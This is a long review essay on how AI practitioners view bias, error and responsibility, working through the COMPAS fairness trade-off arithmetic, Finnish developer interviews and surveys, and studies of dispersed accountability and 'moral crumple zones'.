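This argument leaves out a step, because a programmer's prejudice has to reach the system by some route, such as the choice of records, the labels people attach to them or the outcome the model learns to predict. Sometimes it does. One team in Holstein's study suspected that the people it paid to mark essays for training data were letting irrelevant things affect the marks. But a prejudiced maker can still produce an unbiased system. A kitchen scale weighs everyone's flour alike, whatever its maker's prejudices. Bias can also arise without anybody's prejudice, as it did in the car-wash model.

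How bias enters a system determines the remedy. Another of Addis and Kutar's participants warned that a company which automates its existing decision process will copy the biases in it, and preferred to start from the data and "see what the data is telling us". That would help if the old process contained a rule that the facts did not support, but not in Amazon's case, because its data consisted largely of its past decisions.

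The second source is *Design Requirements for AI-based Services Enriching Legacy Information Systems in Enterprises* (2020), by Frick, Brünker and colleagues. They interviewed ten managers at a German retail group about adding AI to old business software, then surveyed 101 managers. None of the interviewees they quote mentions bias. The researchers themselves write, citing an earlier paper, that because developers train these services, the services "might contain considerable human bias". They also cite research suggesting that AI can reduce unintentional bias in human decisions. Their paper is therefore not evidence that practitioners, or even managers, think bias is inevitable.

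The third source is an engineer interviewed by David Widder and Dawn Nafus. Pant and colleagues quote the engineer as saying that there is "always a risk" that an automatic translation is biased. This is a much weaker claim than saying that every translation is biased, because a translation can carry that risk and still turn out to be unbiased.

That leaves one person out of six who clearly said that bias is always there, so these early studies do not show that practitioners generally regarded bias as inevitable. Many others may have thought so, and Holstein's survey suggests that most expected to find some unfairness in their own products. But the survey questions did not distinguish between thinking a product probably has a problem and thinking the problem was unavoidable.

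### Why definitions of fairness conflict

The dispute over COMPAS, in which both sides described the data correctly, produced a much stronger argument for the belief. ProPublica compared the program's mistakes and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely to have a low-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for everyone, because about the same share of black and white defendants with such a score went on to reoffend.

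Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how both could be right. Her proof uses four quantities, which can differ from group to group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk.
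- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.

Northpointe's fairness criterion was predictive parity, meaning an equal PPV for each group. ProPublica's was error rate balance, meaning equal false positive and false negative rates. High overall accuracy can hide poor results on any of these measures. One police modeller told Veale and colleagues that a model for predicting road collisions looked 100% accurate to senior managers because almost none of its 40 million records involved a crash. Its PPV was 20%, so four out of five of its warnings were wrong.

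The four quantities are linked by simple arithmetic. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. If a share PPV of all flags are correct, then for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. The group contains (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend, and dividing by that number gives Chouldechova's equation:

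FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ. For example, let the tool have a PPV of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups, and let half of Group A reoffend but only a fifth of Group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 350 | 140 |
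| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 150 | 60 |
| PPV | 350/500 = 70% | 140/200 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 60/800 = 7.5% |

A person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in Group A as in the other group. This can happen even if nobody is careless or prejudiced. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool must flag more people to catch 70% of them. Because 30% of flags are wrong, more flags mean more wrong ones. Group A also has fewer people who will not reoffend, 500 instead of 800, so the wrong flags affect a larger share of them.

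An agency could require equal false positive rates, but the groups would then be unequal on another measure. Lowering Group A's rate to 7.5% while keeping the PPV at 70% would mean missing 82.5% of Group A's reoffenders. If the agency set both the false positive and false negative rates at 30% for both groups, a high-risk label would mean a 70% chance of reoffending in Group A but only about 37% in Group B.

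Chouldechova tested this on ProPublica's data, which covered 6,150 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Over two years, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. With equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was closer to two, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than white ones. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff for "high risk", a score above 4 out of 10, was too low and that 7 was more suitable, but Chouldechova found large gaps at that cutoff too.

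She also calculated how such a gap can affect sentencing. A court might give a longer sentence to everyone labelled high-risk and a shorter one to everyone else. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average sentence would then differ between two groups by the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk label adds 12 months, non-reoffenders in Group A will serve an average of 12 × (0.30 − 0.075) = 2.7 months more than those in Group B.

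Jon Kleinberg and colleagues reached a similar result at the same time, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their result applies to scores on a scale, while Chouldechova's equation applies to a yes-or-no label. A score is calibrated if it matches the reoffending rate in each group, so that 30% of people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, whichever group they belong to. As Chouldechova summarises the result, if a score is calibrated, the two groups cannot have the same average score both among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders.

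A short calculation shows why. If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals the group's base rate, p. If x is the average score among reoffenders and y is the average among non-reoffenders, then p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. If two groups have different base rates but the same x and y, the equation holds for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which means the score predicts every case perfectly.

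### Which disparities are necessary

These proofs show that a practitioner is right to say that any useful risk score will look unfair by at least one of these measures when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The result applies equally to a judge who sorts defendants into high-risk and low-risk without a computer, so it is no reason to think software is more biased than the people it replaces.

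A tool can still satisfy any one of the criteria, and a given use may not call for the others, so the result does not prove that every system is unfair. Chouldechova points out that some American authorities use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble, so a person wrongly labelled high-risk may receive a benefit. She also stresses that fairness is a social and ethical idea, and that no statistical criterion can therefore settle by itself whether a system is fair.

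The proofs also do not determine the size of the gap. If a better tool had a PPV of 90% and a false negative rate of 10%, the false positive rates in the example would fall to 10% and 2.5%. Group A's rate would still be four times as high, but the gap would shrink from 22.5 percentage points to 7.5, and the tool would mislabel far fewer people. Developers who cite the theorem to explain a large gap still have to show that they could not have built a more accurate tool.

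The base rates may also be wrong, since they come from records. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 36% and 24%. A developer who uses those records will face the conflict between criteria even though the two groups reoffend at the same rate. The justice modeller had this worry about convictions. This gap in the records is not mathematically inevitable, because a government could keep better ones, though doing so may be slow and expensive.

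Even with the same data and accuracy, a team usually has some choice about which people the tool's errors affect. Suppose 100 of the 500 people the tool flags in Group A are borderline cases, half of whom reoffend, and Group B has no borderline cases. If the team raises the cutoff so that the tool no longer flags these 100 people, the tool makes 50 fewer false positives and 50 more false negatives. Accuracy in Group A stays at 70%, but its false positive rate drops from 30% to 20%, which narrows the gap with Group B's rate from 22.5 points to 12.5.

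With the new cutoff, however, the tool misses 40% of Group A's reoffenders instead of 30%. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. Anyone who accepts those estimates may prefer the original cutoff, but its larger gap would then be a choice rather than inevitable.

Where base rates are equal, the theorem does not require any gap. For example, two hiring models might assess the same 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with equal numbers of good candidates in each group. If one model judges 900 men and 700 women correctly, and the other judges 800 of each correctly, both are 80% accurate, but the first makes three times as many mistakes about women as about men. A team that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer one model over the other.

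Such alternatives can exist because many models may fit the same data about equally well, as the eight hiring rules did in the example of inductive bias. One contractor told Veale and colleagues about a similar freedom in building a risk score for knife crime among gang members. The contractor agreed a target accuracy of about 75% with the police, then cut 18,000 possible variables down to 8. The contractor also built versions with and without sensitive variables and showed the police how much accuracy each one gained. Other sets of variables might also have met the target, with errors that harmed different people.

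Some people will object that the fairer hiring model achieves equality partly by misjudging 100 more men. They would rather improve the model for women without changing the results for men. More or better data about women might do that, which may be why 73% of the teams in Holstein's survey that had tried to fix a fairness problem had collected more training data. But a fairer model of equal accuracy may not exist for a particular task, and a team may not find it if it does.

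Chance can also mislead a team that is searching for a fairer model. If two groups both have a true error rate of 20% and the team tests the model on 100 people from each, chance alone can easily produce a measured gap of up to about 11 percentage points in either direction. A team that tries 20 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap may have picked a model whose gap was small by chance, so it should test that model again on new people. Teams that do not know their users' race or sex, like many of those that Holstein and colleagues interviewed, cannot measure the gap between those groups directly.

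## 2019 to 2020: developers accept that their systems will make mistakes

Few practitioners interviewed up to 2018 called bias inevitable. Soon afterwards, developers in Finland agreed on the broader point that no AI system can be free of faults. A group at the University of Jyväskylä reported their views in several papers in 2019 and 2020. Most developers in the main study had taken steps to make faults rarer or less harmful, but one had prepared little more than an apology. In a companion study, some developers thought a prototype raised no questions of responsibility.

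### Six developers at five companies

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people in Finland for the main study in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*. Two were data scientists at the same large software company. The others were the head of development at a small healthcare software firm, the technology chief of a small firm serving process industries such as paper-making, a designer at a multinational consultancy, and the head of AI development at a multinational vehicle company.

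The interviewers mostly avoided the word "ethics", because people understand it so differently, and asked practical questions instead, such as whether the company could trace a decision back to the person who made it. When they did ask about ethics, all six said that taking it into account was useful but that the company's AI development practices did not do so.

The researchers took the second answer to mean that the companies had no clear method for dealing with ethics, not that they did nothing about it. The head of development at the healthcare firm said that strict regulation already settled many of these matters, so the team thought about ethics even less. A team that answers "no" can therefore be working under tighter controls than one that answers "yes".

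The researchers analysed the interviews with a "commitment net", a model that Pekka Abrahamsson devised in 2002 to study how software teams improve their working methods. For each interviewee they recorded a concern, what drove it (such as a law or a customer's demand) and any action the person had taken. A concern counts as commitment only if action follows. Five of the six interviewees wanted developers to be able to understand how the system worked, but the researchers found no action by two of them. In a separate paper on the method, *AI Ethics in Industry*, Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) wrote a little more cautiously that a concern without action "points to a lack of commitment".

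The rule is a sensible guard against empty statements, but it depends on what counts as an action. For the concern that a system might make mistakes, the researchers listed "accept the (minimal) odds" as an action. Read literally, this would make a developer who merely accepts errors as committed as one who tests for them. The researchers partly recognised this problem, since they treated a plan to apologise and react case by case as a sign of weak commitment.

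The researchers concluded that developers expect machine learning to "inevitably result in some degree of unpredictability". The strong wording may be their own, since none of the remarks they quote contains the word "inevitable", and in their background section they call accidents with autonomous vehicles "arguably inevitable" however good the software is. The one interviewee they quote on preventing unpredictability, the head of development at the healthcare firm, said that his team had removed functions to make its system more predictable and had so far managed to explain every faulty result.

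"Unpredictability" also covers two different problems: not knowing which attempts will fail, and not knowing whether the failure rate will change. The researchers imagine an automatic coffee machine that succeeds eight times out of ten. If that rate is stable, the owner can predict roughly how many cups will fail in a month, but not which ones. If somebody moves the machine to a colder room or changes the beans, the rate may change. Most models that learn from data have the first problem. Developers have more control over the second, because they can restrict where and how people use the system.

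### What the developers did about expected errors

The researchers recorded how each interviewee tried to prevent unpredictable behaviour, what they would do after a mistake, and how they dealt with possible harm. Sorted by their effect, the main responses were:

| Response | Who gave it | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Removing functions or narrowing the use of machine learning | Healthcare, process industry, consultancy | Prevents errors in whatever the team removes |
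| Representative training data, training for designers | Senior data scientist | Makes errors less likely |
| Validating the model | Vehicle company | Can reveal errors before release |
| Pilots | Process industry, consultancy | Can reveal errors while few people are exposed |
| Use only in confined spaces | Consultancy | Limits whom an error can reach |
| Backup systems | Vehicle company | Limits the damage from an error |
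| Making even wrong decisions harmless | Consultancy | Removes the harm but not the error |
| Finding causes, fixing bugs, retraining on mistakes | Healthcare, process industry, consultancy | Makes a repeat less likely |
| Accepting small odds of error or harm | Data scientist, healthcare, process industry, vehicle company | None |
| Apologising afterwards | Both data scientists | None |
| No action on possible harm | Senior data scientist | None |

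Four of the six accepted some chance of error or harm. Three of those four also took specific steps against it: the healthcare firm removed functions, the process-industry firm ran pilots, and the vehicle company validated its models and had backups. The fourth, the more junior data scientist, when asked about errors, spoke only of being aware of them, deciding which were acceptable, being ready to react and apologising.

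Removing a function is the surest of the preventive steps, because a system cannot make mistakes at a task it no longer performs, but users lose the function. Removing it also shows that some of the unpredictability came from a choice about what to build.

Validation is less certain. Suppose a model makes one serious error in 1,000 uses, and the team tests it on 300 cases. The chance that the test reveals no errors is 0.999^300, or about 74%. If the model passes and customers then use it 100,000 times, they can expect about 100 serious errors. A larger test would help, as would one aimed at the situations where the team most fears failure.

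Backups can greatly reduce the risk of failure if they fail for different reasons from the main system. If the main system fails once in 1,000 uses and the backup fails independently once in 100, both fail together once in 100,000. But if they share a sensor and that sensor causes most of the failures, the backup adds little protection.

Accepting a risk can be reasonable once a team has done all this, since the alternative may be to build nothing. The head of AI development at the vehicle company gave the clearest standard, that a system should do less harm than people do in the same situation. An outsider can check this, unlike "small odds", but it is only a minimum. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people over a certain distance and the automated vehicles injure 80. The vehicles meet the standard, but if a known sensor fault caused 30 of the 80 injuries, the company could still have prevented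 them.

### Which harms counted, and who had to guard against them

Like the data analyst who said that no one would die because of a statistical tool, these developers thought of harm mainly as physical injury. Some said their system could do no direct harm even if it went wrong, for instance because it only analysed business data. This overlooks what people do with the analysis. A faulty sales forecast can lead a company to close a shop and dismiss the staff.

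Vakkuri and colleagues were also concerned about effects that appear only when many systems are in use. Human drivers may behave oddly near autonomous cars out of caution, and this may confuse the cars. A developer who tests one car on a closed track will not see this effect.

Developers took responsibility more personally when their systems could cause physical harm. The head of development at the healthcare firm felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users, while the others talked more about contracts, customers and delivering what they had promised. The researchers concluded that developers ignore social and emotional effects. That may be too strong, because the researchers deliberately left fairness out of the study. If they had asked whether a system might treat some groups worse than others, they might have heard more about social harm.

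The developers took what precautions they could but left the final responsibility to the user, such as a doctor or factory worker, who had to judge the system's suggestions critically. Yet the developers also thought that users had little use for technical details. The technology chief of the process-industry firm said that workers in paper plants "don't really know what happens inside the system" and did not need to know.

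The researchers considered these two views hard to reconcile, and in some cases they are. But a user can catch an error without understanding a neural network. The user needs some independent information and an idea of when the system tends to be wrong. A doctor who has examined the patient may notice that a suggested diagnosis does not fit the symptoms. A plant worker who sees a recommended setting but no other measurement to compare it with has to trust it or ignore it. The developer has made that worker responsible for catching errors without providing the information needed to do so.

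Four of the six practitioners had tried to explain their systems to users or customers in simple terms. One, the designer at the consultancy, worried about how to tell users that the information would not always be perfect, but had not really spoken to any of them. The researchers found no such effort by the head of development at the healthcare firm, who did talk to customers about reducing the risk of harm.

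### "Just a prototype"

Developers also felt less accountable when they saw their work as unfinished. *This is Just a Prototype* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) gave a fuller account of three healthcare projects that Vakkuri and colleagues had described briefly the year before. The teams had little time and money, and five of the eight interviewees were junior staff. When asked about responsibility, a developer of an indoor navigation tool answered, "It is just a prototype". The data analyst on the tool for detecting social marginalisation called it an experiment that did not really have "any responsibility issues".

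These teams were working with real customers and testing their prototypes in practice, so this answer is less reasonable than it would be for software that never leaves the laboratory. One tool analysed speech and could influence whether doctors diagnosed a memory illness, and people could take its test unsupervised. Its developers thought it enough to emphasise that the tool only advised doctors and made no diagnosis. Someone who takes the test alone and does badly may be frightened long before seeing a doctor, but none of the three teams had considered stress as a possible harm.

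A prototype also shapes the product that follows. Vakkuri and colleagues point out that some early decisions, such as how the system will learn, are hard to undo. For example, a team that builds a speech tool around recordings of native speakers may have to collect new data and repeat much of its testing before the tool works for anyone else. By then, the poor results for other speakers may look like a limit of the technology.

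None of the eight had a plan for unexpected behaviour once the system was in use. The navigation team told its test users that the tool was still under development, and only the team with the diagnostic tool had taken steps to monitor errors in use. A consultant on the marginalisation project did not expect errors, because the algorithms did the calculations and so "it doesn't really make mistakes". This is the opposite of the view that no system can be fault-free, but it led to the same lack of preparation. The consultant overlooked that a program can add up a child's risk factors correctly and still pick out the wrong child if the factors are poor signs of trouble.

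The prototype defence came up again in a study of students that Pant and colleagues later treated as evidence about practitioners. *Ethically Aligned Design* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) followed five teams of four or five undergraduates who had to design a futuristic product. The course required them to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics for making ethical decisions. When asked who was accountable for their designs, the teams argued that these were only concepts and prototypes, said the end user was accountable, or could not answer.

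*Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (Vakkuri and Kemell, 2019), a longer report on the same teams, quotes one team that said it would have had to think about lawsuits if its product had been real and somebody had stolen it and killed a person with it. The team had already thought about misuse and decided to register the product to its owner biometrically, so that nobody else could operate it. These students took a precaution against a harm even though they disclaimed accountability for it.

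The researchers defend the use of students by citing earlier studies that found little difference between students and professionals. One of those studies was about estimating how a change would affect delivery times, which has little to do with feeling responsible for an injury. The students had no customers or employer, and their work could not hurt anyone, so their answers are weak evidence about practitioners who have those responsibilities.

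The researchers also concluded that the mere presence of an ethical method had made the teams more responsible. But they had no comparison group without the method, and the teams disliked it. One team called the method a burden and said they got much more out of discussing the issues. Group discussion may therefore have caused most of the change, though the teams might not have held those discussions if the course had not made ethics a requirement.

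### A survey of 211 companies

To see how common such attitudes were, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020), in *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, surveyed 249 people at 211 software companies. Of these companies, 111 were Finnish, 53 were American and the rest came from 18 other countries. The researchers put most of the questions face to face and bought the American answers through SurveyMonkey, an online survey service. They asked respondents how much they could "personally affect the functionalities of the software developed in your organization", and 68% chose an answer from 4 to 7 on a scale that ended at "full authority". Many of the other questions asked how far they agreed with a statement. These results bear most directly on expected errors:

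| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The company had a fallback plan for irregularities | 48% |
| The company had had problems because its system behaved unexpectedly | 34% |
| The system could not be misused | 51% |
| The respondent felt personally responsible for any harm the software caused | 49% of those who answered |
| Meeting mandatory standards was enough, and beyond that users had to keep themselves safe | 36% of those who answered |
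| The respondent skipped the question about liability or did not know | 39% |

Pant and colleagues later reversed the first figure, reporting that 48% of companies had no plan. The true share without one is unclear because some of the remaining respondents did not know whether their company had a plan. Since 16% skipped the question about personal responsibility, the 49% of those who answered that felt responsible were about 41% of everyone surveyed.

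Respondents were less inclined than the six interviewees to leave safety to users. Only 36% did so, and only once the company had met its legal obligations. How much this leaves to users depends on the industry, because a medical software maker that meets every mandatory standard has done a lot for safety, while a company in an unregulated field may have done nothing.

The percentages cover all 211 companies, only 106 of which developed AI. The researchers had planned to compare these companies with the rest but found the two groups' answers so similar, even on unpredictability, that they published them together. If machine learning inevitably makes software less predictable, as the interview study concluded, the companies that developed AI should have reported more trouble with unpredictability than the others.

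This may be because machine learning is often a small part of an AI product, and because ordinary code also fails in ways its programmers did not expect. The survey may also have been too small to show a difference. With about 105 companies in each group and 34% reporting problems overall, chance could produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference smaller than that. The result does not refute the interviewees, but it also does not support the idea that AI developers face a special kind of unavoidable error.

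Most respondents called their systems predictable, but 34% had run into unexpected behaviour, which the researchers thought might be a contradiction. Both answers can be true if a system nearly always does what its makers expect. A company with one bad surprise in five years might reasonably call its software predictable, though it would still need a plan for the next one.

The researchers found no notable differences between Finnish and American companies, except that more of the Finnish ones worked in regulated industries. Later research has reached a wider population, though unevenly. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025) surveyed AI development teams, and of the 411 people who gave their location, 201 were in North America, 118 in Europe, 43 in Africa and only 16 in Asia.

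Probably fewer than 48% of companies were really prepared for errors in 2020. From respondents' written answers, the researchers got the impression that companies handled these matters less well than their ratings implied. For example, 43% said they could trace decisions back to individuals, but many of their written answers made the researchers doubt it. Companies could also mean very different things by a "fallback plan". At the vehicle company in the interview study, it would have meant a backup system, and at the software company, a willingness to react and apologize.

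## Since 2020: who answers for a failure that is called an accident

A plan to apologise after a failure doesn't settle who should have prevented it. Most practitioners interviewed since 2020 know that AI systems can do harm. They have named lawmakers, employers, clients, suppliers, users and sometimes the machine as the ones who should answer for it. Each answer has some merit, but together they can leave a victim with nobody to turn to. Calling the failure an accident can have the same effect.

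### How 21 Australian practitioners divided responsibility

Everyone Orr and Davis interviewed considered ethics a critical part of their work. They knew about notorious failures such as the COMPAS risk scores and the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, but they were less sure who should prevent similar failures.

Many practitioners put the law first. One in the public sector said that an organisation's "number one priority" is whether its use of data is legal, and that whether the use is ethical is "nice to think about". Someone at a company saw an advantage in strict laws, because a chief executive who wants to behave well can tell shareholders that the law requires it. Others trusted their employer's values without being sure what those values were. One described working for a "highly, highly ethical company" with a motto that guided the whole business, but could not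 remember what its letters stood for.

Practitioners assigned much of the remaining responsibility to clients, who in this study included senior executives and research funders. One said they would advise a client and refuse to do anything illegal, but "ultimately, it's up to the client". Another said that when executives tell data scientists only to maximise profit, the company's advertisements can end up on a neo-Nazi site that nobody wanted to support, because its visitors click so often.

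The practitioners kept the technical decisions for themselves, partly because nobody else could make them. One academic said that somebody always tells you "what to do, not how to do it". Another practitioner reported that accountability never came up with clients, who did not know enough about algorithms to ask. A client who cannot judge a model is unlikely to overrule the person who built it, so practitioners have more power than their complaints about clients suggest. The public-sector practitioner admitted that people in the field often make trade-offs "naively", without understanding how those trade-offs affect others.

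Once a product was in use, the practitioners passed part of the responsibility to its users. One compared supplying technology to making a gun that a soldier fires: "you just did your job and you made the tool". Another hoped that the public would abandon companies that proved untrustworthy, which may work for a music app but not for a risk score, because a defendant cannot choose a different one.

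The practitioners also held the machine partly responsible, because a system that learns can change in ways its designers did not plan. The public-sector practitioner worried that designers might set out to improve people's lives and discover years later that they had made them worse. But the same person's example, Facebook's privacy violations, was foreseeable. In this account, nobody at Facebook had thought the practices were safe, but the company wanted more clicks and advertising, so "you didn't have to think about any other consequences".

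Orr and Davis call it "near inevitable" that systems will go awry, and they conclude that dividing responsibility this way leaves no simple answer about who is to blame when one fails. As in the Finnish studies, the strongest statement that failure is inevitable comes from the researchers rather than the practitioners.

### The accident argument, step by step

The remark that "sometimes accidents happen" came from an academic who was imagining how designers would justify a death caused by a medical system. The academic's argument has four steps:

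1. The system had a fault, and a patient died because of it.
2. The designers had done a safety analysis.
3. The analysis missed the fault because the system was so complicated.
4. The designers were therefore not negligent, and the death was an accident.

Besides the other steps, the conclusion requires that the analysis was good enough and that it was reasonable to use such a complicated system on patients.

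A team can do a safety analysis and still be careless, for instance by choosing an easy analysis. To judge the team, we need to know whether established methods, used competently, would have found the fault. Suppose the system has 50 dangerous faults and a review has a 90% chance of finding each. The review will miss five on average and has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of missing none. So the academic is right that a careful team can miss something.

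But suppose a second review uses a different method and also has a 90% chance of finding each fault, independently of the first. The average number of missed faults falls from five to 0.5, and the chance of missing none rises to about 61%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because reviewers tend to overlook the same things. If competent teams in the field normally do the second review, a team that skipped it was negligent, however complicated the system was.

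Sometimes the people in charge already know about the fault. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, killing all 228 people on board. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that Airbus had recognised the problem on this model and was starting to replace the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Even at Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example of a normal accident, the clogged pipe that started the accident had been causing problems for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Perrow could reply that any large plant runs with some known faults, and that nobody expected this one to combine with the others as it did.

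Complexity is also a poor excuse if the designers knew about it. Even if they could not foresee the particular fault, they could see before anyone died that their system was too complicated to check fully. They could have restricted it to cases where a doctor can verify the answer, or tried it on a few patients first. They could also have decided not to release it, as Perrow recommended for nuclear power.

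It can still be right to use a system that nobody can fully check. Suppose doctors working alone make fatal errors with 30 of every 10,000 patients, and doctors using the system with 20. A hospital that rejected the system for its complexity would lose ten more patients in every 10,000. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) point out that people can rarely trace every outcome in aviation or pharmaceuticals either, yet people in those fields can clearly be held responsible for decisions about design and use. By that standard, the designers of the medical system would have to show what evidence they had, when they released it, that it lowered the death rate, and whether they kept checking.

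Some of the Australian practitioners defended machine errors by pointing out that people miscalculate too. This comparison overlooks scale, because a software fault can recur in every hospital that installs the program, while a doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients. It is therefore worth spending much more to find the software fault.

The academic's argument also leaves out who gained from the risk. A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation hopes to benefit from it, but when an insurer saves money by using an unreliable program, the patient bears the risk and the insurer benefits. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict, which they say denied care that doctors had approved. According to Killoran and Park, the families allege that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer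 than 1% of patients appealing.

UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made all the decisions. The case was still in progress in April 2026. If the families are right, the company could not call the wrongful denials an accident, because it expected them and profited from them.

Even when the argument succeeds, it only removes blame. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. None of these requires proof of negligence. The hospital could withdraw the program at once, and strict liability would entitle the family to compensation.

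### Why people who expect problems do not act

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents, all but one of them men. Engineers usually assemble AI products from components made by other people, and they like these components to be modular, so that a person can use one without knowing how it works inside. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought that dealing with it was a job for someone outside their own team.

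Their reasons depended on where they worked in this supply chain. An academic at the top, who had developed a general method for improving models, was pleased that its uses were "potentially endless". He saw no danger in it beyond the ways people can abuse machine learning in general. Another interviewee compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to make gun barrels.

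The engineer who said there is "always a risk" of a biased translation was explaining why bias was not his job. He had built translation demos from existing components and released them as open source. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because other people had written it. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and he thought the final responsibility lay with the client who put the service into use. Widder and Nafus had the impression that he was stating what he took to be facts rather than making excuses.

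At the bottom of the chain, a technical lead who built virtual-reality software for defence companies could see possible harms more clearly, and his company had more control over them because it vetted its customers. But he was glad that programme managers dealt with those customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work.

These engineers are right that nobody can foresee every use of a general tool. But the translation engineer had a particular risk in mind and could have tested for it for all the companies that build on his work. If there are 50 of them and each has to run a two-day test, the testing takes 100 days of work instead of two. Companies that assume he has already done the test will release biased translations. If he tested first, each company would still have to test the translations on its own texts, but it would start with a warning about what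 to look for.

Widder and Nafus also found that engineers do act out of concern for their reputation or sympathy for the end user, and that both motives connect them to work beyond their own team. The translation engineer, for example, was somewhat worried about his company's logo appearing on his demos. Widder and Nafus would rather build on such connections than give engineers longer checklists, which assume that each engineer can oversee the whole system.

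Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues (2021), in *Many hands make many fingers to point*, interviewed 26 people in AI research, law and policy, who also described responsibility as scattered. The interviews drew attention to users, who may know too little about a system to contest its decisions. Slota and colleagues therefore want systems that people can question and adjust during use, which would help even with harms that nobody predicted. The technology company Cisco paid for the research, and 18 of the 26 participants agreed to be thanked by name. People speaking on those terms may be more willing to discuss accountability in general than to describe their own failures.

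Other developers hold back because they are unsure what would be right. For *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (2024), Griffin, Green and Welie interviewed 40 developers around the world in 2022. Of the 37 asked, 27 (73%) had been unsure at some point in the previous five years what was the ethical thing to do with a dataset or model. When asked where they had gone or would go for help, 15 named colleagues, 11 named managers and nine said there was nowhere. Only one mentioned the people the system affected, and nobody mentioned a code of ethics, although nearly 100 exist for AI.

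One developer recalled that companies used to be advised not to collect data on race unless a product needed it. Now they are advised to check that a product works equally well for everyone, which is hard without that data. Most of the developers' problems were dilemmas like this, where the right course was unclear. Less often, they knew what was right but could not do it. Managers' refusals may therefore explain less of the inaction than critics of the industry assume. But the developers had agreed with the interviewer not to discuss specific projects, so readers cannot judge whether the right course was as unclear as the developers thought.

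A robotics developer told Griffin that during development "nobody is going to ask you how ethical issues were considered", but that if people complain, somebody will ask why you did it. A company that works like this first reviews a decision after the harm has occurred, when calling the harm an accident suits everyone involved.

Some ethics staff at technology companies know what to do but lack the authority to do it. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) describes staff who asked their managers to delay a launch so that they could fix a problem, but the managers refused. More senior people could have overruled those managers but had little reason to, since "all of the incentives are around launching". A company that refuses such a request cannot later say that nobody foresaw the problem.

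Professional culture may matter too. The University of Michigan reports that in Cech's study of engineers, those who strongly separated technical work from social concerns were less likely to recognise bias in technology or to think that dealing with it was part of their job. Causation could run in either direction, because engineers who have no say over bias may come to see it as someone else's responsibility.

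Practitioners sometimes succeed when they act. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on AI for military drones, and the project halted. Orr and Davis call this case an anomaly. The employees objected to one project at one company and could write to a chief executive with the power to stop it, which the translation engineer could not do.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

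When everyone else in the supply chain disclaims responsibility, it often falls on whoever was operating the system at the time. Elish calls a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over a "moral crumple zone". They protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

The pilots of Flight 447 are one of her examples. When the speed sensors froze, the autopilot handed over control in a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. One pilot raised the nose, although the remedy for a stall is to lower it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.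 Neither pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

American news reports concentrated on the pilots' failure to understand the situation. The pilots did make a fatal mistake, and had enough height to recover from it. But two of the three had spent most of their flying hours watching automated systems, so they had little practice flying by hand. The aircraft's designers and certifiers had given them the job of taking over in an emergency. Elish argues that control has shifted to the machine and its designers, while American law still makes the pilot directly responsible for the flight. She does not object to automation itself, which has made flying much safer overall.

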